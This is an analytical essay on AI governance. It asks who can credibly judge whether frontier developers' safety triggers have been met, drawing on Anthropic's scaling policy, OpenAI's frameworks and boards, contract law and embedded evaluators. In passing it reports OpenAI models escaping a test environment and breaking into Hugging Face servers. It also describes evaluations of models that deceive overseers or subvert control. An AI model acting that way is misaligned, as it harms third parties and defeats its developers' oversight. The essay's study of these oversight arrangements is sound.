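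Anthropic had mixed incentives at the time. A week later, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, enough to raise at least $56 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as resting the company's business plan on AI that improves itself, which would give investors a reason to welcome the determination. But investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of its prospectus, so Anthropic also had a strong reason to be candid with them. A developer that words a voluntary safety report too favourably faces no such lawsuit. METR's report had also just made a confident "no" harder to defend. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered.

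### Changes in the models, the wording and the evidence

Anthropic answered no in February and yes in November, but the models, the wording and the evidence all changed in between.

The models did improve faster. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Working faster also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments still need computing time.

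Most of the changes in wording made Anthropic less likely to find that the trigger had been met. In February it dropped the easier entry-level threshold, and in July it added the comparison with its fastest past progress. But version 3.0 required that *a model* be able to double the pace of progress, while version 3.4 covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect" across its models, and requires only that it be "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible. The November determination fits the newer wording well but would have fit version 3.0 poorly, since Anthropic did not base it on any existing model.

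The evidence became harder for outsiders to check. In early 2026, Anthropic relied on tests and staff surveys, which METR could criticise in public. By November it was relying on trends and forecasts that were largely secret.

The change in the models probably explains most of the move from no to yes. The change in wording had a less visible effect. In April almost none of the staff surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. Quite possibly a later model could, and Anthropic passed the 2025 threshold before November, but after February nobody had to check. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to modify a threshold or find a way to ignore it when crossing it seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. A drafter can reduce the problem by requiring the developer to keep reporting against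 the old wording for a year after any change.

### What Anthropic had to do once it said yes

The determination did not require Anthropic to pause. Now that it has met the threshold, Anthropic plans under its policy to do ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test systematically whether its models have acquired dangerous goals. It wants its own testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It must publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside review.

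Anthropic had already launched the security projects on the list by April, but the policy gives no completion dates for the list. Anthropic keeps its detailed targets in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. The tougher measures, such as a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not steal or misuse the models, are recommendations for the whole industry.

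The policy is also unclear about when Anthropic must obtain outside review. One part requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But in November Anthropic based its determination on future models and its overall pace, so a literal reader could argue that the threshold has been met but no model is yet highly capable. The list of plans suggests otherwise, because it makes the threshold itself the trigger for outside review. If the two passages ever conflict, the Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, interprets the policy. The chief executive, who shares the final decision on Risk Reports, is also a co-founder.

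### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model had reached that level. The dispute was over what the rating required OpenAI to do.

OpenAI's framework required, among other things, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its overseers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. It argued that OpenAI had broken California's Senate Bill 53 by departing from its own framework.

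OpenAI replied, as it had said in the safety report published with the model, that these safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Fortune that tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

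OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a cyberattack against its owners' wishes. But if a framework attaches safeguards to one rating, readers will expect them to apply whenever a model has that rating. Calvin was right that OpenAI could have amended the text first. OpenAI instead explained its narrower reading in the release documents, so outsiders learned of it only when it already excused the company.

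OpenAI interpreted its own trigger, chose the tests and judged the results. It had no direct test of long-range autonomy and used proxies instead. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing long tasks without help. California's attorney general can enforce the law, but would not say whether an investigation was under way.

When other ways of interpreting an ambiguous phrase in a contract fail, courts often prefer the reading that goes against the party who wrote it. A developer could adopt the same rule by adding one sentence to its framework: "If a requirement has two reasonable readings, we will follow the stricter one until we publish an amendment." This would give the developer a good reason to find ambiguities early.

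### When developers rule against themselves

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that the rating was correct, which is some evidence in the company's favour. It had done the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 is similar.

OpenAI has since gone further by giving GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no active defenders. The institute concluded that the result supports the rating. OpenAI could have argued, as a developer looking for excuses would be expected to, that a simulation proves little about real networks.

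Self-assessment worked in these examples, which counts against the view that a developer will always say "not yet". But in all of them the developer could say that its trigger had been met and still release its product, either by adding safeguards or by judging for itself that the existing ones were enough. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating meant that the company had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has nevertheless released both Astra models despite the rating. A high rating can even help sales, since businesses looking for weaknesses in their own software want a model that is good at finding them.

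Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, reported at the end of November, is a better example of a developer accepting a serious loss. But the plans attached to the automated-research threshold did not call for a pause. The company paused voluntarily and can resume releases when it chooses. There is still very little evidence about how a developer would rule if finding that its trigger had been met obliged it to stop selling for as long as someone else thought necessary.

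### How contract law treats a promisor who is also the judge

If someone makes a promise but keeps an unlimited right to decide whether it applies, courts call the promise *illusory* and do not treat it as a promise at all. In *Strong v. Sheffield*, decided in New York in 1895, a creditor had agreed not to collect a debt "until such time as I want my money". He waited about two years, but the court held that he had promised nothing, because he could have demanded payment at any moment. If Halden wrote "we will stop selling the model if we decide that we should", it would also have promised nothing.

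A promise can be binding even if the promisor must first be satisfied about something. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could obtain leases that were "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out and argued that the buyer had never been bound. The Supreme Court of California held that the buyer was bound because he had to judge the leases in good faith. He could not reject them merely because he had changed his mind about the land.

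Good faith also requires the promisor to consider the matter it has reserved the right to judge. Warner Bros. had a deal with the director Sondra Locke that let it turn down her film proposals. She claimed that it had decided in advance never to work with her. In 1997 a California appeals court allowed that claim to go to trial, because the studio's right to reject proposals it disliked did not allow it to refuse to consider them. A developer that promised to act on dangerous capabilities and then avoided testing for them would be in a similar position.

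Courts apply a stricter test when the question is more practical than personal. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors rejected the metal walls of a factory because their finish looked uneven in bright sunlight. The contract gave its representative the final say. A federal appeals court still upheld a verdict based on whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied, because the finish of an ordinary factory wall, unlike a portrait, is not mainly a matter of personal taste.

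The difference between the two tests matters for self-assessment. Good faith is a test of honesty, and the participants in Babcock's experiment would have passed it because they believed their predictions. A reasonable-person test can catch an honest mistake because it compares the promisor's answer with the one a competent stranger would give.

Anthropic's phrase "if we determine" resembles a satisfaction clause with no stated standard. A drafter could replace it with "if a competent evaluator who had seen all our evidence would find". Anthropic's August finding would probably have met that standard, since most of the researchers at METR who knew the evidence leaned toward the same conclusion. A stronger claim, that the answer was clearly no, might not have met it.

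Rewording a public safety promise would not make it a contract, because the developer usually gets nothing in exchange and nobody in particular can sue. The new standard also has little effect unless someone who doesn't work for the developer examines all the evidence and is free to disagree.

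## Boards, foundations and trusts as judges

The closest candidates for adjudicator are people or bodies that already have authority over the executives, such as outside directors, a parent nonprofit or a trust. Their value in that role depends on who appoints them, who can remove them, what information they get, and whether they can decide that a trigger has been met or only advise. If Halden's chief executive picks the members of its safety committee, can dismiss them and writes the reports they read, the committee's ruling amounts to self-assessment.

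### OpenAI's first board

OpenAI stated on its website that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI. That finding would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. The directors chose their own successors, shareholders could not dismiss them, and the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. But OpenAI published no test for AGI beyond the definition in its Charter. The board's role also covered only OpenAI's own systems, so nobody was assigned to decide when the assist clause applied. The board never made a finding, and in October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

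OpenAI's board was poorly informed about the company. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board that learns about a product launch this way is unlikely to hear promptly about a worrying test result.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days after his dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

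An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode therefore reveals little about how a board would judge whether a trigger had been met, but it does show what can happen to directors whose decision threatens the business. Staff and investors forced them out even though nobody had the legal power to remove them. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If a board ordered OpenAI to stop competing and help a rival, the same staff and investors would have far more to lose. Drafters should therefore consider who could pressure a judge into leaving, as well as who has the legal power to remove one.

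### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to its board (OpenAI, 2024). CEO Sam Altman was a member until that September, when the committee gained the power to delay launches and the computer scientist Zico Kolter became its chair.

The committee's current powers come from the agreements of October 2025. In return for 20 concessions, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. In safety and security decisions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's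 own safety thresholds. The Foundation also has the right to access the company's models, staff and research.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, rather than the committee, first determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and recommends safeguards. Altman or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee can overrule that decision. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the original restructuring plan, points out that, unlike the older framework, the newer one does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. The omission matters because the newer framework is the one OpenAI risks penalties under the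 California law for breaking.

Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. OpenAI hasn't published which models were involved or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it caught serious problems or minor ones.

A power to halt also works differently from a duty to ask permission. If the committee can only halt releases, a model goes on sale whenever the committee is unaware of a problem or too busy to look, whereas a duty to ask permission keeps the model off the market until the committee approves it. Kolter mentioned a "final review" in testimony, which suggests that the company does ask before releasing models. Not For Private Gain says the committee has an approval right over safety and security actions,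 but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that would show how far this right extends.

That right may not cover the most dangerous period. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The break-in happened during testing, so a veto on releases could not have prevented it. The committee also oversees development, and could have demanded changes there if it had known about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee. It also found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors, although the agreements require the company to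 supply the staff the Foundation reasonably needs.

### Nine directors on both boards

According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy site critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. The agreements had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline.

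Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government on testing AI models. OpenAI Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, and that in his government job he will stay out of model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. Two votes out of eleven can't decide much on the full board, but they count for more on a small committee, particularly as one of them belongs to the chair.

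The directors on both boards are supposed to ignore money when they deal with safety, but some have large financial interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites trial documents showing that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but this too is self-assessment, because the company's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

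The Foundation is an interested party too. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth nearly $200 billion. A halt that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $10 billion that it could have spent on charity. This interest is more respectable than private gain, but it still gives the Foundation a reason to avoid a halt.

The agreements also bear on the assist clause, because they require the company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. If deciding whether a rival has come close to AGI is a safety and security decision, the directors must ignore what assisting would cost shareholders, and the committee may have a say. If it is an ordinary business decision, the directors can take that cost into account. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain has asked it to explain that interpretation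 and how it would carry out the clause. A drafter could settle this by adding that any decision under the clause counts as a safety and security decision.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust gets most of its influence from a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, the trust kept this power, and the seven founders received a share of their own carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to choose the other three directors. Ordinary investors can't outvote either the trust or the founders. The trust's share has no expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share lapses once the number of founders who remain at the company and hold it has been below three for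 90 days.

The trust gained this power gradually. It began with one of five seats and was due to reach three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority, but by October one of the trust's seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counts three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders at that point, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trust therefore lacked, for a while, the majority it was entitled to. Anyone relying on a board majority should specify how quickly the trust must fill a vacancy and who breaks ties in the meantime.

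The new structure also includes a check on the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one of the trust's four directors as "designated". If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

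In a serious dispute, the founders would have three directors and the trust three, and the employees could decide who fills the seventh seat. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but many own shares. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff got their chief executive back even without the formal vote that Anthropic's employees have.

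The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less of a conflict of interest as judges than OpenAI's Foundation does. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether this is still possible.

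In October 2026 the trustees were a global health leader, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, because these trustees are well qualified to notice when an executive is being evasive but would need help to judge whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

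Since April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy has let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. It also requires regular briefings for the trust. These provisions give the trust better information but don't let it overrule a finding.

### Who decides that Anthropic has met a threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on Risk Reports, and they don't need the approval of the board or the trust.

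Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust could replace its four directors, who could then try to overrule or replace the executives. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is true only in this indirect sense.

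The board has more direct authority over the executives, and two of the trust's appointees make up its safety and risk committee. But the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. A majority of directors must sign a share prospectus, so a majority signed November's disclosure about the automated-research threshold. Their signatures make them answerable for the disclosure but don't show that they made the finding.

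Replacing people is a crude way to settle a question about a threshold. As with Halden's choice between filtering answers and stopping sales, the more drastic action needs stronger evidence. A trust that can only replace people will therefore fail to act in many cases where a short delay would have been worthwhile, even if its trustees are brave and well informed. Anthropic could fix this by giving the trust, or the board's safety committee, the power to delay a release for thirty days while reviewers finish their work.

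### How much these bodies can be trusted

Boards and trusts have some advantages over outside evaluators. Their members can read evidence that the company would redact before publication, and can act on it without first negotiating access. Directors also have legal duties, and those of OpenAI's directors are unusually strict. Anthropic's directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others whom the company affects, but OpenAI's directors may not do this on safety issues. If they do, two attorneys general can take the company to court.

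Boards, foundations and trusts also last, which matters because the assist clause may not need a ruling for years, by which time an evaluator on a one-year contract will have gone. Their members can change, though. Only one of the four directors who dismissed Altman is still on OpenAI's board, and two of Anthropic's four trustees joined in 2026.

Critics doubt that a legal duty can do much to keep directors impartial when they sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 agreements are stronger than earlier proposals, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A defender could reply that they understand the business. The agreements also require annual training on their separate duties, which may help a little. But Babcock's participants were biased by the side they were on even when trying to predict the judge's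 award accurately, so an instruction to disregard money probably won't remove the bias either. Adding more Foundation directors who have no seat on the company's board would help more.

The more serious objection is that a committee depends on management for information. Even a fully independent committee can't rule on a test it has never heard of. Briefings and access rights help only partly, because executives choose what to mention in a briefing, and a part-time director without staff can make little use of a right to inspect the company's research. Management would find it much harder to withhold information from a committee that had two or three technical staff of its own and a rule that they receive test results at the same time as the chief executive.

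Critics also point out that these bodies seldom use their powers. Kolter's two delays are a decent reply, and a veto can work without being used if executives fix problems to avoid it. But outsiders can't tell whether a committee that never objects is effective or inattentive. A committee could reduce this doubt by publishing each year how many models it reviewed, how many it delayed and why.

Of the bodies compared below, OpenAI's committee has the best powers, and the members of Anthropic's trust have the least to gain. A developer could combine these advantages by letting a body with no financial stake appoint the committee that decides whether a trigger has been met.

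| | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2026 | Anthropic's trust, 2026 | Anthropic's board, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Its own members | The Foundation's board, which shares nine of its eleven directors with the company | The existing trustees | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) |
| Who can remove it | On paper, only its own members; in practice, staff and investors | The Foundation's board | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term; possibly a large majority of shareholders | The trust and the founders, with a possible staff vote on one seat |
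| What information it gets | What management passed on | Broad access rights, but no known staff of its own | Regular briefings, and outside reviews on request | Reports from the executives after they decide |
| Decide or advise | Could decide that OpenAI had reached AGI | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Advises, but can replace four directors | Oversees the executives, who make the threshold finding |

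## Outside experts, courts and public bodies as judges

Directors and trustees are part of the company whose promise they judge. A drafter who wants an outside judge can name an expert panel in a contract, invite assessors into the company, or leave the question to a court or a public authority. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would check whether OpenAI had built AGI, but dropped the arrangement within six months.

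### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The licence covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, so OpenAI could keep AGI for its mission. OpenAI's own nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived, so Microsoft risked losing access to later technology if the board declared AGI early. But OpenAI had a reason not to declare it early, because it depended on Microsoft's money and computers.

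According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement changed the test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end the licence before its technology could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft in full.

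The profit test was a poor definition of AGI. A company could automate most office work and, because of fierce price competition, never come near $100 billion in profit. It could also earn that much from advertising in a mediocre chatbot. Because the test concerned what the systems *could* earn, somebody had to make a forecast, and the published accounts don't identify that person.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The agreement also made less depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also end OpenAI's duty to share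 revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud would last only until AGI.

OpenAI could therefore no longer end the payments just by announcing AGI, though it still gained if the panel confirmed AGI early, and Microsoft gained if the panel confirmed it late. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay under agreed limits on computing power. The contract thus set numerical limits on computing power, which the parties could measure, and used a panel to judge AGI, which they couldn't measure.

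Microsoft (2026) announced the final change on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, concluded that the AGI condition was gone.

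| Terms | Who decided that OpenAI had reached AGI | Effect on each side's interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence | OpenAI's board | OpenAI could escape the licence by declaring early |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Not published; the test was about $100 billion of potential profit | OpenAI could not escape until its systems could pay early investors in full |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared, and a panel verified | OpenAI still gained from an early yes, but less depended on it |
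| April 2026 | Nobody | Neither side's contractual payments or licence depend on the answer |

### What the companies never published about the panel

OpenAI and Microsoft never published who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members, or what would make them independent. They also did not publish the panel's test for AGI, the evidence it would see, or how long it could take. In February 2026 they announced that the definition of AGI and the process were "unchanged", without describing either. OpenAI made no formal declaration of AGI before April, so the panel never had anything to verify.

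The announced terms show one default, which is that revenue sharing continued until the panel verified AGI. Slow deliberation would therefore have favoured Microsoft. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, each month without an answer would have been worth $500 million to Microsoft, and OpenAI would have wanted a strict deadline.

The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could catch a false declaration but not a failure to declare. This made sense in a commercial contract, because a false declaration would hurt Microsoft, and OpenAI had its own reasons to declare AGI when it thought the condition was met. The same design would fail in a safety promise, because Halden could avoid review by never announcing that its model was dangerous.

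The companies said they made the April agreement for "certainty" and "greater predictability", and they were probably sincere. Suppose OpenAI's payments are $6 billion a year for five years, and both companies think a panel is equally likely to end them after one year or let them run in full. OpenAI will pay either $6 billion or $30 billion, or $18 billion on average. A fixed total of $18 billion would cost it the same, and neither company would have to fight over a verdict worth $24 billion. The companies had also just had a dispute about whether their agreement allowed a large cloud deal that OpenAI made with Amazon in early 2026. Microsoft hinted that it might challenge the deal but took no legal action.

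A safety promise can't rely on fixed dates the way a deal between two companies to split money can, because the companies mostly care about how much each gets. A promise to add safeguards by 2030 is too late if the dangerous model arrives in 2028, and premature if it arrives in 2035. Dates can settle when somebody must check a safety trigger, but somebody still has to decide whether it has been met.

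### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside assessors already do much of the work that such a decision requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a six-person team from METR "employee-like access" and had provided company computers and a workspace. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), reports that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive material.

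These terms are much better than those METR had a few months earlier. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, partly by using a version without the usual safeguards and by reading the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before METR could publish it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also worked under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It didn't redact anything, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it is weak evidence of how the company would have treated a harsh review.

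Although Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment, METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers can therefore see where evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

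### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI named four groups, each with its own topic: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research is checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control. In its first assessment, METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for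 OpenAI. He approves of the groups chosen but considers their access well short of what Altman promised.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused.

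| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert control | OpenAI's tests of model alignment |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
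| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public material |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's protocols also allow for disclosure periods, so an assessor may have to wait before publishing. A delay of a few weeks would matter little for a general safety report, but it would matter a great deal if a launch depended on the finding.

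Several safety researchers criticised these limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

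The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit for anyone judging whether a trigger has been met. A developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and they are the most likely to meet a capability threshold first. However, Transluce will give its complete findings, including those about internal models that the public may never see, to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

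### Findings without rulings

None of these assessors decides whether a promise applies. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but the finding triggered nothing because Anthropic's policy left that determination to Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

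Halden could give an assessor's finding legal or practical force by naming the assessor in its promise. It would then need an answer it could act on. A researcher with incomplete evidence might sensibly answer "plausible", but Halden's sales staff couldn't tell from that whether they can ship the model. Apollo's method comes closer to what an adjudicator needs, because Apollo asks the developer to make specific safety claims and then tries to verify or refute each one. One claim it will test at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A developer could promise to restrict a model's internal use unless the assessor verified that claim.

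Short pilots also leave long periods without assessment. A six-week visit covers less than an eighth of a year, and a model could cross a threshold the week after the assessors leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI, asked a California state court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He made the request as part of a lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers described GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. He also argued that OpenAI's new board lacked the expertise to decide independently whether a model was AGI.

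The paper was weak support for the claim that GPT-4 was AGI, since an incomplete version of AGI is arguably not yet AGI. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 qualified and said it had no founding agreement with Musk for him to enforce. Musk withdrew the case on June 11, 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and no court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He filed a new suit in federal court that August. That suit reached trial in 2026, but over whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose.

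### What a court needs before it can rule

A court will hear only a real dispute brought by someone with a legal stake in it. Musk wasn't a party to Microsoft's licence. In California, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties made it to benefit that outsider and would reasonably expect such a lawsuit. Microsoft could have sued over a premature declaration of AGI, but an ordinary person worried about AGI probably couldn't have. OpenAI's assist clause has the same problem, because OpenAI has no contract with a rival it declines to help.

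The court also needs a text it can apply. If a contract used the Charter's definition, a judge would have to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. Suppose an AI system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations earn only 40% of all wages. The system would meet the definition if "most" refers to occupations, but not if it refers to wages. Judges routinely settle such questions by looking at the contract's purpose and what the parties told each other while negotiating. They would have much less evidence for interpreting a sentence that a company wrote alone and published on its website.

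In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. If Halden's promise applies when its model "can break into" a company network, a court will require a probability above 50% that it can, although the earlier calculation suggested that the public would want Halden to act at 10%. The drafter can fix this by writing the lower figure into the trigger. The plaintiff would then have to show, by the same standard of proof, only that there is at least a 10% chance that the model can break in.

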